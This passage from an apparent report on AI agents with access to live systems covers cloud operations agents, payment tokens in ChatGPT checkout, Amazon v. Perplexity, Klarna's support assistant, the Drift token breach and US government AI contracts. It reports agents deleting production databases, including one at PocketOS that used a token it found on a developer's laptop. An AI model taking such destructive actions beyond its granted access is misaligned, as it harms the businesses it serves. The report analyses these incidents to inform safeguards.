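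Some older apps took much longer to fix. Under Replit's previous system, a copied app could share a database with the original, and Replit shut down those shared databases only on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. Its documentation still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both development and production. It also notes that users can store a password among an app's secrets to connect the app to a database that Replit doesn't manage. Replit's ban on changing production data may not protect such a database, and if the agent can use the password, the user is in much the same position as Crane was with his forgotten token.

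### Agents sold for running live systems

Cloud companies also sell operations agents, which examine a running system, look for the cause of a fault, and either repair it or propose a repair. Railway's version is a chat assistant in the dashboard and the company's command-line tool. Abdelwahab says it can manage services, find out why a deployment failed, and open pull requests to fix a customer's code. It holds all destructive operations for the user's review. Reading logs and opening a pull request therefore seem to need no approval.

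Abdelwahab doesn't define "destructive", so it is unclear whether the term covers restarting a busy service, which deletes nothing but could cut off customers in the middle of a payment. Railway has a feature that holds proposed changes, including added services and altered settings, until the user deploys them. He doesn't say whether everything the agent does passes through it.

Kiro has a stricter default. It asks for approval before every action until the user decides otherwise, so the customer determines what it may do without approval. An engineer who tires of the questions can remove them one by one, and the December outage suggests how far an engineer can loosen the default. Replit's ban stays in place even if the user tires of it, but it can delay repairs. If a faulty update corrupts live records at night, the agent can find the damage but has to wait for a person to repair it.

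Stripe's minions avoid this trade-off by staying on isolated machines, but agents doing operations work can't, because the system they need to fix is in production. Just-in-time access, combined with a two-day window in which the hosting company can reverse deletions, may suit this work better than a total ban. The agent could then end an outage without being able to destroy anything permanently.

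Railway also runs a server through which outside agents such as Cursor and Claude Code can manage its customers' systems. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach. The server issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still do damage by using a permitted tool in the wrong project, and an agent on a developer's laptop can still use any other token it finds there, as PocketOS's did. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's design makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. Crane complains that Railway was promoting this server to users of coding agents the day before his database disappeared.

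### Why three incidents give no failure rate

These incidents became public because someone had a reason to publicise them. Amazon employees talked to a newspaper, and Lemkin and Crane posted on X. The AI Incident Database built its entries from the published reports. An agent that repairs 500 servers without trouble doesn't get news coverage or a database entry, so a collection of reported incidents contains almost no successes.

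Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of changes that agents made to production systems, which the statements from Amazon, Railway and Replit don't include. Suppose that agents at a hosting company make a million such changes in a year and cause ten serious outages, or one for every 100,000 changes. If engineers cause one for every 50,000, the agents' failure rate is half the engineers' rate. If the agents made only 200,000 changes, the same ten outages would make their rate two and a half times the engineers' rate, though the news coverage could be identical.

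The number of failures is uncertain too. Some companies keep outages quiet, and others record them under a different cause, as Amazon did with its misconfigured role. Still others go uncounted because logs put an employee's name on an agent's work. But journalists are more likely to report a deletion if an AI system caused it than if an engineer did it by hand. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Surveys of how often agents act outside their scope at least start from a defined group of organisations, though they depend on what respondents noticed and were willing to admit.

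Hosting companies could measure part of this themselves. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, so it can count how many its customers reverse in that time. Each reversal is a near miss that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Railway could also compare agents' requests with people's if it could tell them apart. To do that, it would first need to give agents their own credentials, because its API handled the agent's request at PocketOS exactly like a script's.

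## Agents that pay: card-network tokens and checkout inside ChatGPT

The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database was long-lived and worked across the whole account. The payment token for a purchase through ChatGPT's checkout works only once, at one shop, up to a set amount and until a set time. It gives the agent no standing access, although other parts of the arrangement last between purchases.

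OpenAI launched checkout inside ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), a buyer taps "Buy" beside a product, then confirms the order, address and payment without leaving the chat. The checkout runs on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for passing orders and payments between an AI system, a buyer and a shop. OpenAI wrote the protocol with Stripe, and anyone may use it. Both companies earn money from it, with shops paying OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase.

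### From a tap to a charge

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out the payment rules. After the buyer confirms, OpenAI sends the card details directly to the shop's payment processor, the company that collects its card payments. OpenAI also sends an allowance that specifies the maximum amount, the currency, the shop, the checkout session and an expiry time. The processor stores the card and returns a token, a string of characters that stands for the card within those limits. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which uses it to charge the card.

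Neither the shop nor the language model needs the card number. OpenAI's own systems do handle it, though OpenAI prefers to send a network token, a substitute number issued by Visa or Mastercard. When the shop charges the payment, the card network matches the token to the real card and asks the buyer's bank to approve or decline, as it has done for phone wallets for years.

OpenAI must also attach at least one risk signal, such as a score for "card testing", in which thieves try out stolen numbers. Each request from OpenAI is signed and carries an identifier and a time, so the processor can show in a later dispute what OpenAI asked for and when. The request has no field for the buyer's signature, so the evidence that she agreed is in OpenAI's records.

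### A vase for $58.86

Suppose a buyer asks ChatGPT for a vase and picks one at $48.00. With $6.50 for postage and $4.36 for tax, the total is $58.86. She confirms at three o'clock. OpenAI asks the shop's processor for a token with a maximum of $58.86, valid for this shop and this checkout until half past three. A minute later the shop charges the token, the processor confirms that the charge is within the token's limits, and her bank approves it.

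If the shop's software had added $10 for gift wrapping, the total of $68.86 would have exceeded the maximum and the processor should have refused it. A thief who copied the token after the sale could not spend it, because the shop had already used it. Someone who copied it earlier could have spent $58.86 at most, and only on this order. A thief with the card number could try it at any shop until the bank cancelled the card.

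The limits don't help if ChatGPT shows her the wrong vase. If she wanted one 30 centimetres tall and this one is 13, the payment still goes through, and her own reading of the order is the only check. The limits also don't affect which shop she sees. OpenAI, which charges a fee to shops that offer the checkout, says that products with it get no preference in its results. But according to the same announcement, when several shops sell the same product, whether they offer the checkout is one factor in how OpenAI ranks them, along with price and quality.

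If she returns the vase, the shop refunds her through its own processor, as with any other order. The shop and its processor also handle settlement and disputed charges.

### What the buyer signs and how long it lasts

The Agentic Commerce Protocol currently allows one kind of permission, "one_time". Adyen, a payment processor that competes with Stripe, lists the same single value in its documentation. The company requesting the token chooses when it expires, and OpenAI's specification sets no maximum, so an unused token could remain valid for weeks. In OpenAI's example values, the request is dated 25 September 2025 and the token expires on 9 October. A sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment* sets the expiry at the last second of 2025. These dates mainly illustrate a format.

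Two other permissions last longer than any token. The buyer's card can stay saved in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has a key it uses to request tokens from each processor. Someone who gained control of both could request a new token for every purchase, so the limit on each token would do little to stop them. The remaining protection would come from the processor's and the bank's fraud checks. The buyer can withdraw her permission by removing the card. If a processor cancelled OpenAI's key, ChatGPT payments would end for every shop that relied on it.

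Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the buyer herself signs a "mandate", a digital record that the shop, the bank and others can check. If she is present, she signs the exact basket. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs instructions in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. For example, if she signs on Monday for a heater under $90, valid until Friday, the agent has standing access for those four days and could buy one for $84 on Thursday.

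If the shop charges $120, the limit the buyer signed is strong evidence for her. If the agent buys a fan heater when she wanted an oil-filled one, the strength of her evidence depends on how clearly she described the heater. Google's long-term plans for AP2 include purchases across several shops and real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents. These purchases would have no final price at the start, so an absent buyer could sign only limits, and the agent would make more of the decisions.

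In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, which adapt the network tokens the two companies already issue. The network ties each token to a particular agent as well as to a cardholder. The cardholder approves the agent and sets conditions such as a spending limit, and the network can check each payment against them. Because this permission can cover repeated purchases, it is closer to standing access than OpenAI's one-time token. The permission is also easy to withdraw, since cancelling one agent's token leaves the card working everywhere else.

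These schemes overlap. For instance, a request under the Agentic Commerce Protocol can carry a network token, so a buyer may rely on both OpenAI's limits and the card network's.

### Announcements and actual purchases

At launch, checkout inside ChatGPT was available only to users in the United States, who could buy one item at a time from American sellers on the marketplace Etsy. OpenAI's announcement said that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and that over a million shops on Shopify, which hosts online stores, were "coming soon". The 700 million included people who used ChatGPT for any purpose, and neither figure measured purchases.

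In March 2026 OpenAI began letting shops send buyers to their own checkouts and shifted its focus to helping people find products. The change suggests that shops or buyers wanted checkout inside ChatGPT less than the launch implied. The one-time token is still a good example of a tightly limited permission.

The card networks reported small numbers too. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of payments started by agents, while its network handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. In March 2026 the Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live payment carried out by an AI agent. The payment went through the bank's real payment systems in a controlled test, and customers could not yet make such payments themselves. Both announcements came from companies that want to sell the service, and they show that the technology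 works but not that people use it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can also shop without any of these protocols by using the customer's account, where her card and address are already saved. Comet, a web browser released in 2025 by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent that does this. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (9th Cir. 2026), the agent takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next.

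Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it told the company again afterwards. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a label that browsers send to websites. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when its agent was active and let Amazon block it. A company that expects a store to refuse its agent therefore has a reason not to identify the agent.

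Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), the complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

Amazon argued that a customer can give an agent her own permission but not Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, traces this argument to a 2016 case in which the same appeals court ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures. Users had willingly shared their logins with Power, but the court held that Facebook could still withdraw Power's access and that Power broke the law by continuing after a formal demand to stop. Amazon also argued that Perplexity's servers direct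 the agent, so its actions are Perplexity's.

Perplexity replied that its computers never connect to Amazon's. It said the customer's browser makes the connection, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in an address and card number at checkout, and that the agent has no intention apart from the customer's. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes its complaint that agents don't have eyes to see Amazon's advertising. Law360 reported that Perplexity accused Amazon in its appeal of trying to protect its own AI tools. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, which gives it a motive, but it could still be right about who may enter its systems.

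The trial judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, though she had indicated that it was a close call. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon would probably show that Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, whatever the customers had allowed. The appeals court soon suspended the ban and overturned it on 4 August.

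The appeals judges reasoned that the hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer, meaning a person or a company, and they treated the agent as a tool. On the evidence before them, the customer accessed Amazon's servers, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions. They added that courts must read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading might make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime.

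The court found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the shop forbids the agent. Power Ventures still stands, and the judges distinguished it partly because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. They limited the ruling to this law and this evidence, and left open whether Perplexity could owe damages for what its agent does. In a footnote, they said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

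The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm thin. Amazon had argued, for example, that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court considered this harm abstract and thought it unclear how much customers would blame the agent for a worse experience when they had chosen to use it. Amazon's expert described only one security risk that involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

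Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the August ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on those servers never connecting to Amazon's, so evidence that they did would matter a great deal.

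Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reports that at a hearing on 20 November the trial judge thought at least one claim in Amazon's new complaint, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. By 1 December, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, the judge had trimmed the complaint but let Amazon try to prove its claims about Perplexity's agent on iPhones and iPads.

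### A shop can end access for everyone

On Sunday 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

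The comparison fits an app that sells a restaurant's meals under its own brand. It fits less well when a customer with an account uses software to order for her, since shops don't usually choose their customers' browsers. But an agent, unlike a browser, decides what to put in the basket, a difference Amazon stressed in court.

Meta said at Muse's launch that secure storage lets the assistant use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. This protects against password leaks much as a token protects a card number, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in.

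A customer can stop using an agent only for herself, while Amazon can block it for every customer if it can recognise it. The trial judge found that Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost well above the $5,000 minimum that the hacking law requires.

### Why card payments have tighter limits

A one-time payment token grants less access than any credential in the cloud incidents. It covers one payment at one shop, up to a maximum amount, and it expires. This is mainly because card companies faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Any shop that takes a card could charge too much or lose the number to a thief, so card networks created substitute numbers, and banks began checking each payment for signs of fraud before approving it.

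Liability gave the card industry a reason to pay for these protections. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the bank or the shop bears the rest. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database through Railway's API, PocketOS and its clients suffered the loss, so Railway had less to lose from a token that was too broad. Card payments are also easier to undo. A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later, while Railway added a 48-hour delay to API deletions only after the PocketOS incident.

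These rules handle theft better than agents' mistakes. If a stranger uses a stolen card, the cardholder plainly didn't authorise the purchase. If her own agent buys the wrong heater, a bank could reasonably say that she authorised the purchase by authorising the agent, and she might then depend on the shop's returns policy. A signed limit helps her if the agent exceeded it, but not if the agent bought a poor heater for $84, within the limit.

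The tight limits also apply only to payments made through a token that has them. An agent working in a customer's Amazon account pays with the card saved there, and Amazon receives what looks like an ordinary order. If she asks for one vase at $48 and the agent orders ten, the $480 charge may well go through, because nothing records that she wanted only one. A support agent whose key lets it issue refunds of any size is just as loosely limited.

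Some purchases are hard to reverse even with a good token. A shop can take back a vase, but not a gift-card code that someone has already spent. A limit on each purchase also gives less protection as permissions begin to cover many purchases, so a reusable permission needs a daily limit too, as the shop's refund agent did.

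## Agents inside customer accounts: Klarna's assistant and the Drift breach

When a shopper returned something bought on credit, a support worker used to open her account and correct what she owed. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets people pay for online purchases later or in instalments, gave much of this work to an AI assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. The assistant is still the best-known example of an agent working inside ordinary people's accounts.

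### What the assistant can change

Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine, reported at the launch that Klarna's assistant handled refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes, payment problems and invoice errors in 23 countries and more than 35 languages. It also told customers their balance and upcoming payments and explained why they had a particular spending limit. Customers could ask for a human instead.

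Some of these jobs, such as explaining a spending limit, need only read access, but a cancellation changes the customer's account. Refunds are harder to classify. OpenAI, which presents Klarna as a success story for its models, describes the assistant as "managing refunds and returns". The assistant may issue refunds itself, or it may collect the details and file a request for other software or a person to settle. Neither description mentions a maximum amount, an approval step or the credential the assistant uses.

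Suppose a customer buys a coat for $90 in three payments of $30 and sends it back after the first. If the assistant records the return correctly, she gets $30 back and owes nothing. If it records the return against the wrong order, she still owes $60 and will probably notice when the next payment is due. If it accepts a return that never happened, Klarna or the shop loses $90, and the customer has no reason to complain. Requiring the shop to confirm that the parcel arrived would catch this last error without anyone reading the chat.

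Mistakes like these would cost Klarna little. The figures it gave at launch cover conversations, minutes and staff but not mistaken changes, so any error rate has to be assumed. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and if one in a thousand had ended with a wrong change, 2,300 accounts would have been affected. Klarna's customers owe $124 on average, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), so about $285,000 a month would be in question, compared with quarterly revenue of just over $1 billion. But each of the 2,300 customers would have to dispute a bill, perhaps with the same assistant.

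Klarna remains responsible for such errors. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, its main subsidiary is an authorised bank under Swedish supervision, and the bank's board is ultimately responsible for managing "customer outcome risk". The bank's definition includes services operated in ways that lead to poor results for customers. Failing to cancel a debt that should have been cancelled fits that definition, whether a clerk or the assistant made the error.

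### Two-thirds of the chats

Klarna said that the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month and did the work of 700 full-time support workers. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Klarna, the average conversation fell from 11 minutes to two, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and the company expected profits to improve by $40 million that year. All these figures come from Klarna, which was promoting itself as an AI company and later listed its shares in New York.

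Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that the company normally needed about 3,000 support workers and now needed a little over 2,000. The 700 it no longer needed were about a quarter of the total, far less than the assistant's two-thirds share of chats. This is probably because the assistant handled mostly short, easy questions, such as when a payment was due, while people handled the long ones. Some of the staff may also have worked on phone calls or emails, which the chat figure doesn't include.

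If so, the fall from 11 minutes to two is weak evidence of how fast the assistant settles a disputed invoice. The drop in repeat inquiries could mean that the assistant solved more problems the first time, or that some customers gave up.

The support workers were outsourced, according to Siemiatkowski, so the fall in Klarna's own workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 doesn't measure how many workers the assistant replaced. Klarna has sometimes linked its own job cuts to AI, though. In a half-year statement reported in the Irish Examiner's *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*, it said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more as AI took over customer queries. It still equated the assistant's work with that of 700 employees.

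By November 2025 the figure had risen to 853, and Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025), a customer-service trade publication. Part of the 22% increase may reflect more customers asking more questions rather than a larger role for the assistant. Klarna's active customers grew by 8% in the year to June 2026. The newer figure also doesn't show whether the assistant's share of chats had risen above two-thirds.

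Klarna does not seem to have published a newer figure. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, it credits "AI-enabled productivity gains" and cost discipline with supporting its spending plans, but does not separate out the assistant's contribution. Operating costs grew 16% that quarter while revenue grew 27%. This pattern would be expected if software were doing more of the work, but also if Klarna were selling more of its most profitable loans.

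### A change of course in 2025

In September 2025, as Klarna prepared to list its shares in New York, Siemiatkowski told Reuters that the company had "over indexed a little bit" and had spent six months trying to correct course. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), which carried the interview, describes this as Klarna slowing its use of chatbots after moving too fast.

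If poor service was the reason, that seems to conflict with Klarna's claim at launch that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. Both could be true if most of the chats were easy, so that customers with difficult problems barely affected the average satisfaction score, or if service got worse after the first month. Klarna hasn't released data that would settle the matter, but the admission probably deserves more weight than the launch claim because it was against the company's interest.

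The change of course does not seem to have reduced the assistant's workload, since Klarna's own estimate of that workload had risen by November 2025. Klarna may have added people for the cases the assistant handled badly and left the assistant's access to accounts in place.

Klarna could presumably switch the assistant off within minutes, but by its own estimate it would then need the equivalent of 853 more full-time workers. If its contractors could train 100 workers a week, customers would face longer queues for about two months. Klarna could replace the assistant more easily than a company with no support staff, because people still answer many of its chats. Its ability to remove the assistant therefore depends less on the assistant's software permissions than on how many trained people Klarna and its contractors keep.

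In November 2026 Klarna began testing a second assistant, which works for the customer instead of Klarna's support department. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), the assistant finds and buys a product and lets the customer pay when the product arrives. The Paypers' *Klarna launches AI assistant for shopping* adds that it books restaurants and babysitters, handles returns, files receipts and drafts email replies, which the customer approves before they are sent. To draft replies, it can presumably read at least some of the customer's messages. Only a small group has access so far.

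Klarna says that customers make the final decisions, but *Klarna KI-Assistent* (etailment, 2026) points out that the announcement doesn't explain how they approve a purchase. Approving each order with a tap would resemble the checkout inside ChatGPT, while a general instruction to "buy the heater when it gets cheaper" would give the assistant standing access to the customer's credit.

### How a company limits a vendor's agent

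Klarna's support assistant serves one company, but many other businesses buy a ready-made assistant from a vendor, which then needs access to each buyer's systems. Drift, an AI chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, was one such assistant. Businesses used it to talk to visitors and potential buyers, and could connect it to their email and to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

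The buyer limits such a product's access mainly when connecting it. An administrator chooses which systems to link and, for some of them, which accounts. Drift's email connection, for example, reached only the Google Workspace mailboxes that a customer had specifically set up for it. In Salesforce, Drift worked through a connection user, an identity whose activity the customer could see in its logs. An administrator can normally restrict which records such a user may open and how long its sessions last. For agents that handle money, a restricted payment key, such as the Stripe key that Sema4.ai's customers supply, also limits access.

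Suppose a furniture retailer buys a support agent to answer questions about deliveries. The agent needs to read orders and open support cases, but it does not need the sales team's list of future deals or every employee's login details. If the retailer connects the agent through an administrator's account because that is quicker, the agent can see all of this. Its daily work would not reveal the extra access, because it would answer delivery questions the same way.

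A narrower connection also makes the product less useful. A sales assistant gives better answers when it can see a visitor's past purchases and open support cases, so both the vendor and the buyer's sales team have reasons to ask for more access. The person who will have to deal with a breach is often not involved in that decision.

### The Drift breach

In August 2025, an intruder stole the tokens that Drift held for its customers and used them to copy data from those customers' Salesforce databases. Google investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected, though fewer may have lost data.

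The fullest account comes from Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They work for Google's threat-intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate the breach. Google also runs Workspace, where the intruder accessed some mailboxes. The advisory says that neither Workspace nor Salesforce's core platform was at fault. Google and Salesforce both benefit from that conclusion, though no published facts contradict it.

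The intruder was active in Salesforce from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. The copied records included customer accounts, support cases, possible sales, and details of the customers' own Salesforce users. Larsen and colleagues report that the intruder copied these records but do not report any changes to them, so the damage came from read access.

The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys, including keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Companies' sales databases contain such credentials because people put them there. A customer with a technical problem may paste a password into a support case, which stays on file for years. Someone with read-only access to the case can then use the password, which may let them change a system that the original token never reached.

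The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which software uses to get a new access token whenever the old one expires. The advisory doesn't give an expiry date for the refresh tokens. The intruder was able to use them for at least ten days, and they would presumably have kept working if no one had stepped in, so they gave whoever held them standing access.

### Ending the access

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft worked with Salesforce to revoke every active Drift token for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Field Effect reports that Salesforce later disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's technology, so businesses that used Salesloft's other products with Salesforce lost those connections too.

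Central control helped here because Salesloft and Salesforce could end the access for all 700 customers at once, much as Amazon could block a shopping agent for all its customers. If each customer had needed to find and cancel its own token, some would have taken weeks, and a few would never have read the warning.

The first revocation, on 20 August, covered only Salesforce tokens. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, switched off the connection, and told all Drift customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

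Google also advised customers to search their databases for passwords and keys, replace any they found, and check whether anyone had used them. Cancelling a Drift token did not disable an Amazon key that someone had pasted into a support case in 2023 and that the intruder now had. The work might take an afternoon at a company with few such secrets, but it could take weeks at one with ten years of support cases, and staff there could not be sure they had found everything. The intruder had deleted some traces of its searches, but the logs survived, so customers could still look for signs of copying.

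### What the AI had to do with it

In the Drift breach, a person or group took the data using credentials that belonged to an AI product. The outcome would have been the same if Drift had been a calendar or mailing-list tool with the same tokens. The breach is therefore not evidence that chat assistants misbehave, and it differs from the deletions at PocketOS and SaaStr, where an agent carried out the destructive step itself.

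The Drift breach is good evidence of the risk of letting one vendor hold lasting credentials for many customers. The intruder used tokens stolen from Salesloft's systems to get into hundreds of customers' databases, instead of having to break into each customer separately. A hypothetical vendor running a refund agent for 300 shops would have the same weakness. Drift's customers could do little about it individually. A customer that gave Drift a token with narrow access lost less, but it still depended on Salesloft to keep the token safe.

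AI products may make this problem more common. An assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more systems, so its vendor has a stronger reason to collect tokens than, say, a vendor of online forms. It is unclear how much stronger, because companies were already connecting hundreds of ordinary apps to Salesforce before chat assistants arrived.

Some protections work even when the vendor makes mistakes. Google's list of addresses linked to the intruder includes rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, so Salesforce evidently accepted Drift's tokens from at least some places unconnected to Drift. If it had accepted them only from Salesloft's own servers, a copied token would have been useless anywhere else, although an intruder working from inside those servers would still have got through.

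Short-lived credentials would also have helped, but only partly. If every token had expired at the end of a conversation, an intruder who stayed in Salesloft's systems for ten days could still have gathered new ones as customers kept using Drift. Once Salesloft shut the intruder out, though, the stolen tokens would soon have expired without anyone having to list which ones to revoke.

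## US government contracts for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Businesses that used Drift bought the product and then connected it to their own customer records. The US government splits these steps between offices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, has arranged cheap access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for most of the federal workforce. An agency that orders one of them gets a model for its staff and then decides what to connect it to.

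### From one dollar to pay-per-use

On 5 August 2025 GSA added Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue from which agencies can order on terms GSA has already agreed. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency on 6 August. GSA then offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 on 12 August and Gemini for 47 cents per agency on 21 August.

These offers are part of OneGov, a programme that GSA started in April 2025 to negotiate for the whole government at once. The Medicare agency's chief information officer defended the idea in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* by asking whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate separately for similar services. FedScoop also found officials who doubted that near-zero prices could last.

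GSA's announcement listed the price of Claude as $1 per agency, but later reports give it as $1 per user. An agency with 50,000 employees would therefore pay either $1 or $50,000. Both are far below the $9 million a year it would pay at OpenAI's usual licence fee of $15 per user per month.

In August 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. The three offers were due to end on 30 September. OpenAI was the first to agree new terms. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* describes an agreement that waives the licence fee and gives agencies half off normal usage prices. It runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028.

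Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, and on 27 October GSA announced a 40% discount on Claude usage. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* notes that GSA gave no end date. Earlier in the year, during a dispute over military use, GSA (2026) had removed Claude from the schedule and restored it after a court order.

Google still charges a flat 47 cents for a whole department to use Gemini. The offer, already extended once, expired on Sunday 15 November. Two days later GSA's website listed a new end date of 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Google declined to comment. Until then, agencies pay for ChatGPT and Claude by usage, so if Google's flat price covers heavy use, Gemini is the cheapest of the three for any agency that wants to run agents all night. Of the three offers, only Google's included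 ready-made agents and tools for staff to build their own in its original announcement.

### What the meter measures

Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. If an agency pays $5 per million tokens after the discount, a clerk who asks 20 questions a day, at 2,000 tokens each, costs it 20 cents a day. An agent that reads and writes 30,000 tokens on each of 10,000 applications overnight costs it $1,500. Neither would add to the bill under a flat price.

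This is why the analysts quoted in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* expect budget problems. Gartner says that customers can't easily see how vendors calculate token use, and Forrester warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Metered billing might help with oversight, since an agent that got stuck and read every application five times would cost $7,500 a night, and somebody would probably ask why. But a destructive action can be too short to stand out on a bill. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds and would hardly have added to the charges.

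The new terms also drop any minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency can try a model on one small job and stop at any time at no cost under the contract. However, software written around one provider's model may need changes before it works with another's. The FBI has tried to avoid this by designing its AI uses so that it can swap models, as its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, explained in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

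An agency that stays with a vendor depends on the discount. If nothing else changes, the end of a 40% discount raises the bill by two-thirds, and the end of a 50% discount doubles it.

State, local and tribal governments can now buy on the same terms as federal agencies, though some already had their own deals. In July 2026 California arranged a 50% discount on Claude for its departments, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). This may or may not be cheaper than GSA's 40% discount, depending on the price each discount applies to.

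The most important change for agents is that the Claude discount covers the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to the model. A benefits office could write a program that sends Claude each new application as it arrives, without an employee opening a chat window. Claude would still return only text, such as "income document missing". The program might show that text to a caseworker, or it might use its own database credential to mark the application incomplete and send a letter. The office would pay the same for the model in both cases, and GSA would see no difference.

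### Three and a half million people with access

GSA (2026) says that its AI agreements have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion. Smeltzer said in May that more than 120 orders had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people. The 3.5 million figure therefore seems to count everyone whose agency placed an order, including employees who have never used the tools.

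The savings come to $400 for each of those employees. GSA's announcement doesn't explain the calculation, but if it compares the nominal prices with list prices, it counts savings on licences that agencies would never have bought at full price.

OpenAI's figures are also imprecise. In August a spokesperson claimed over a million users across federal, state and local government. In its September release, the company made the weaker claim that over a million government employees "have access", and said the new agreement extends access to about 23 million people. Anthropic reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February 2026, but the president told agencies to stop using Claude that month, so the starting point may have been unusually low.

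A White House budget official said that over three-quarters of the largest agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). A State Department official estimates that the department's in-house chatbot saves each person about two hours a week.

### What health department staff can use

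On 5 November 2026, Amy Gleason said that employees at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), can use models in a web browser to compare and analyse documents but lack agent capabilities. Gleason runs the U.S. DOGE Service, a White House technology office, and is a deputy administrator at CMS. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that access to the model "is one step" and that the real change will come from connecting it to the work.

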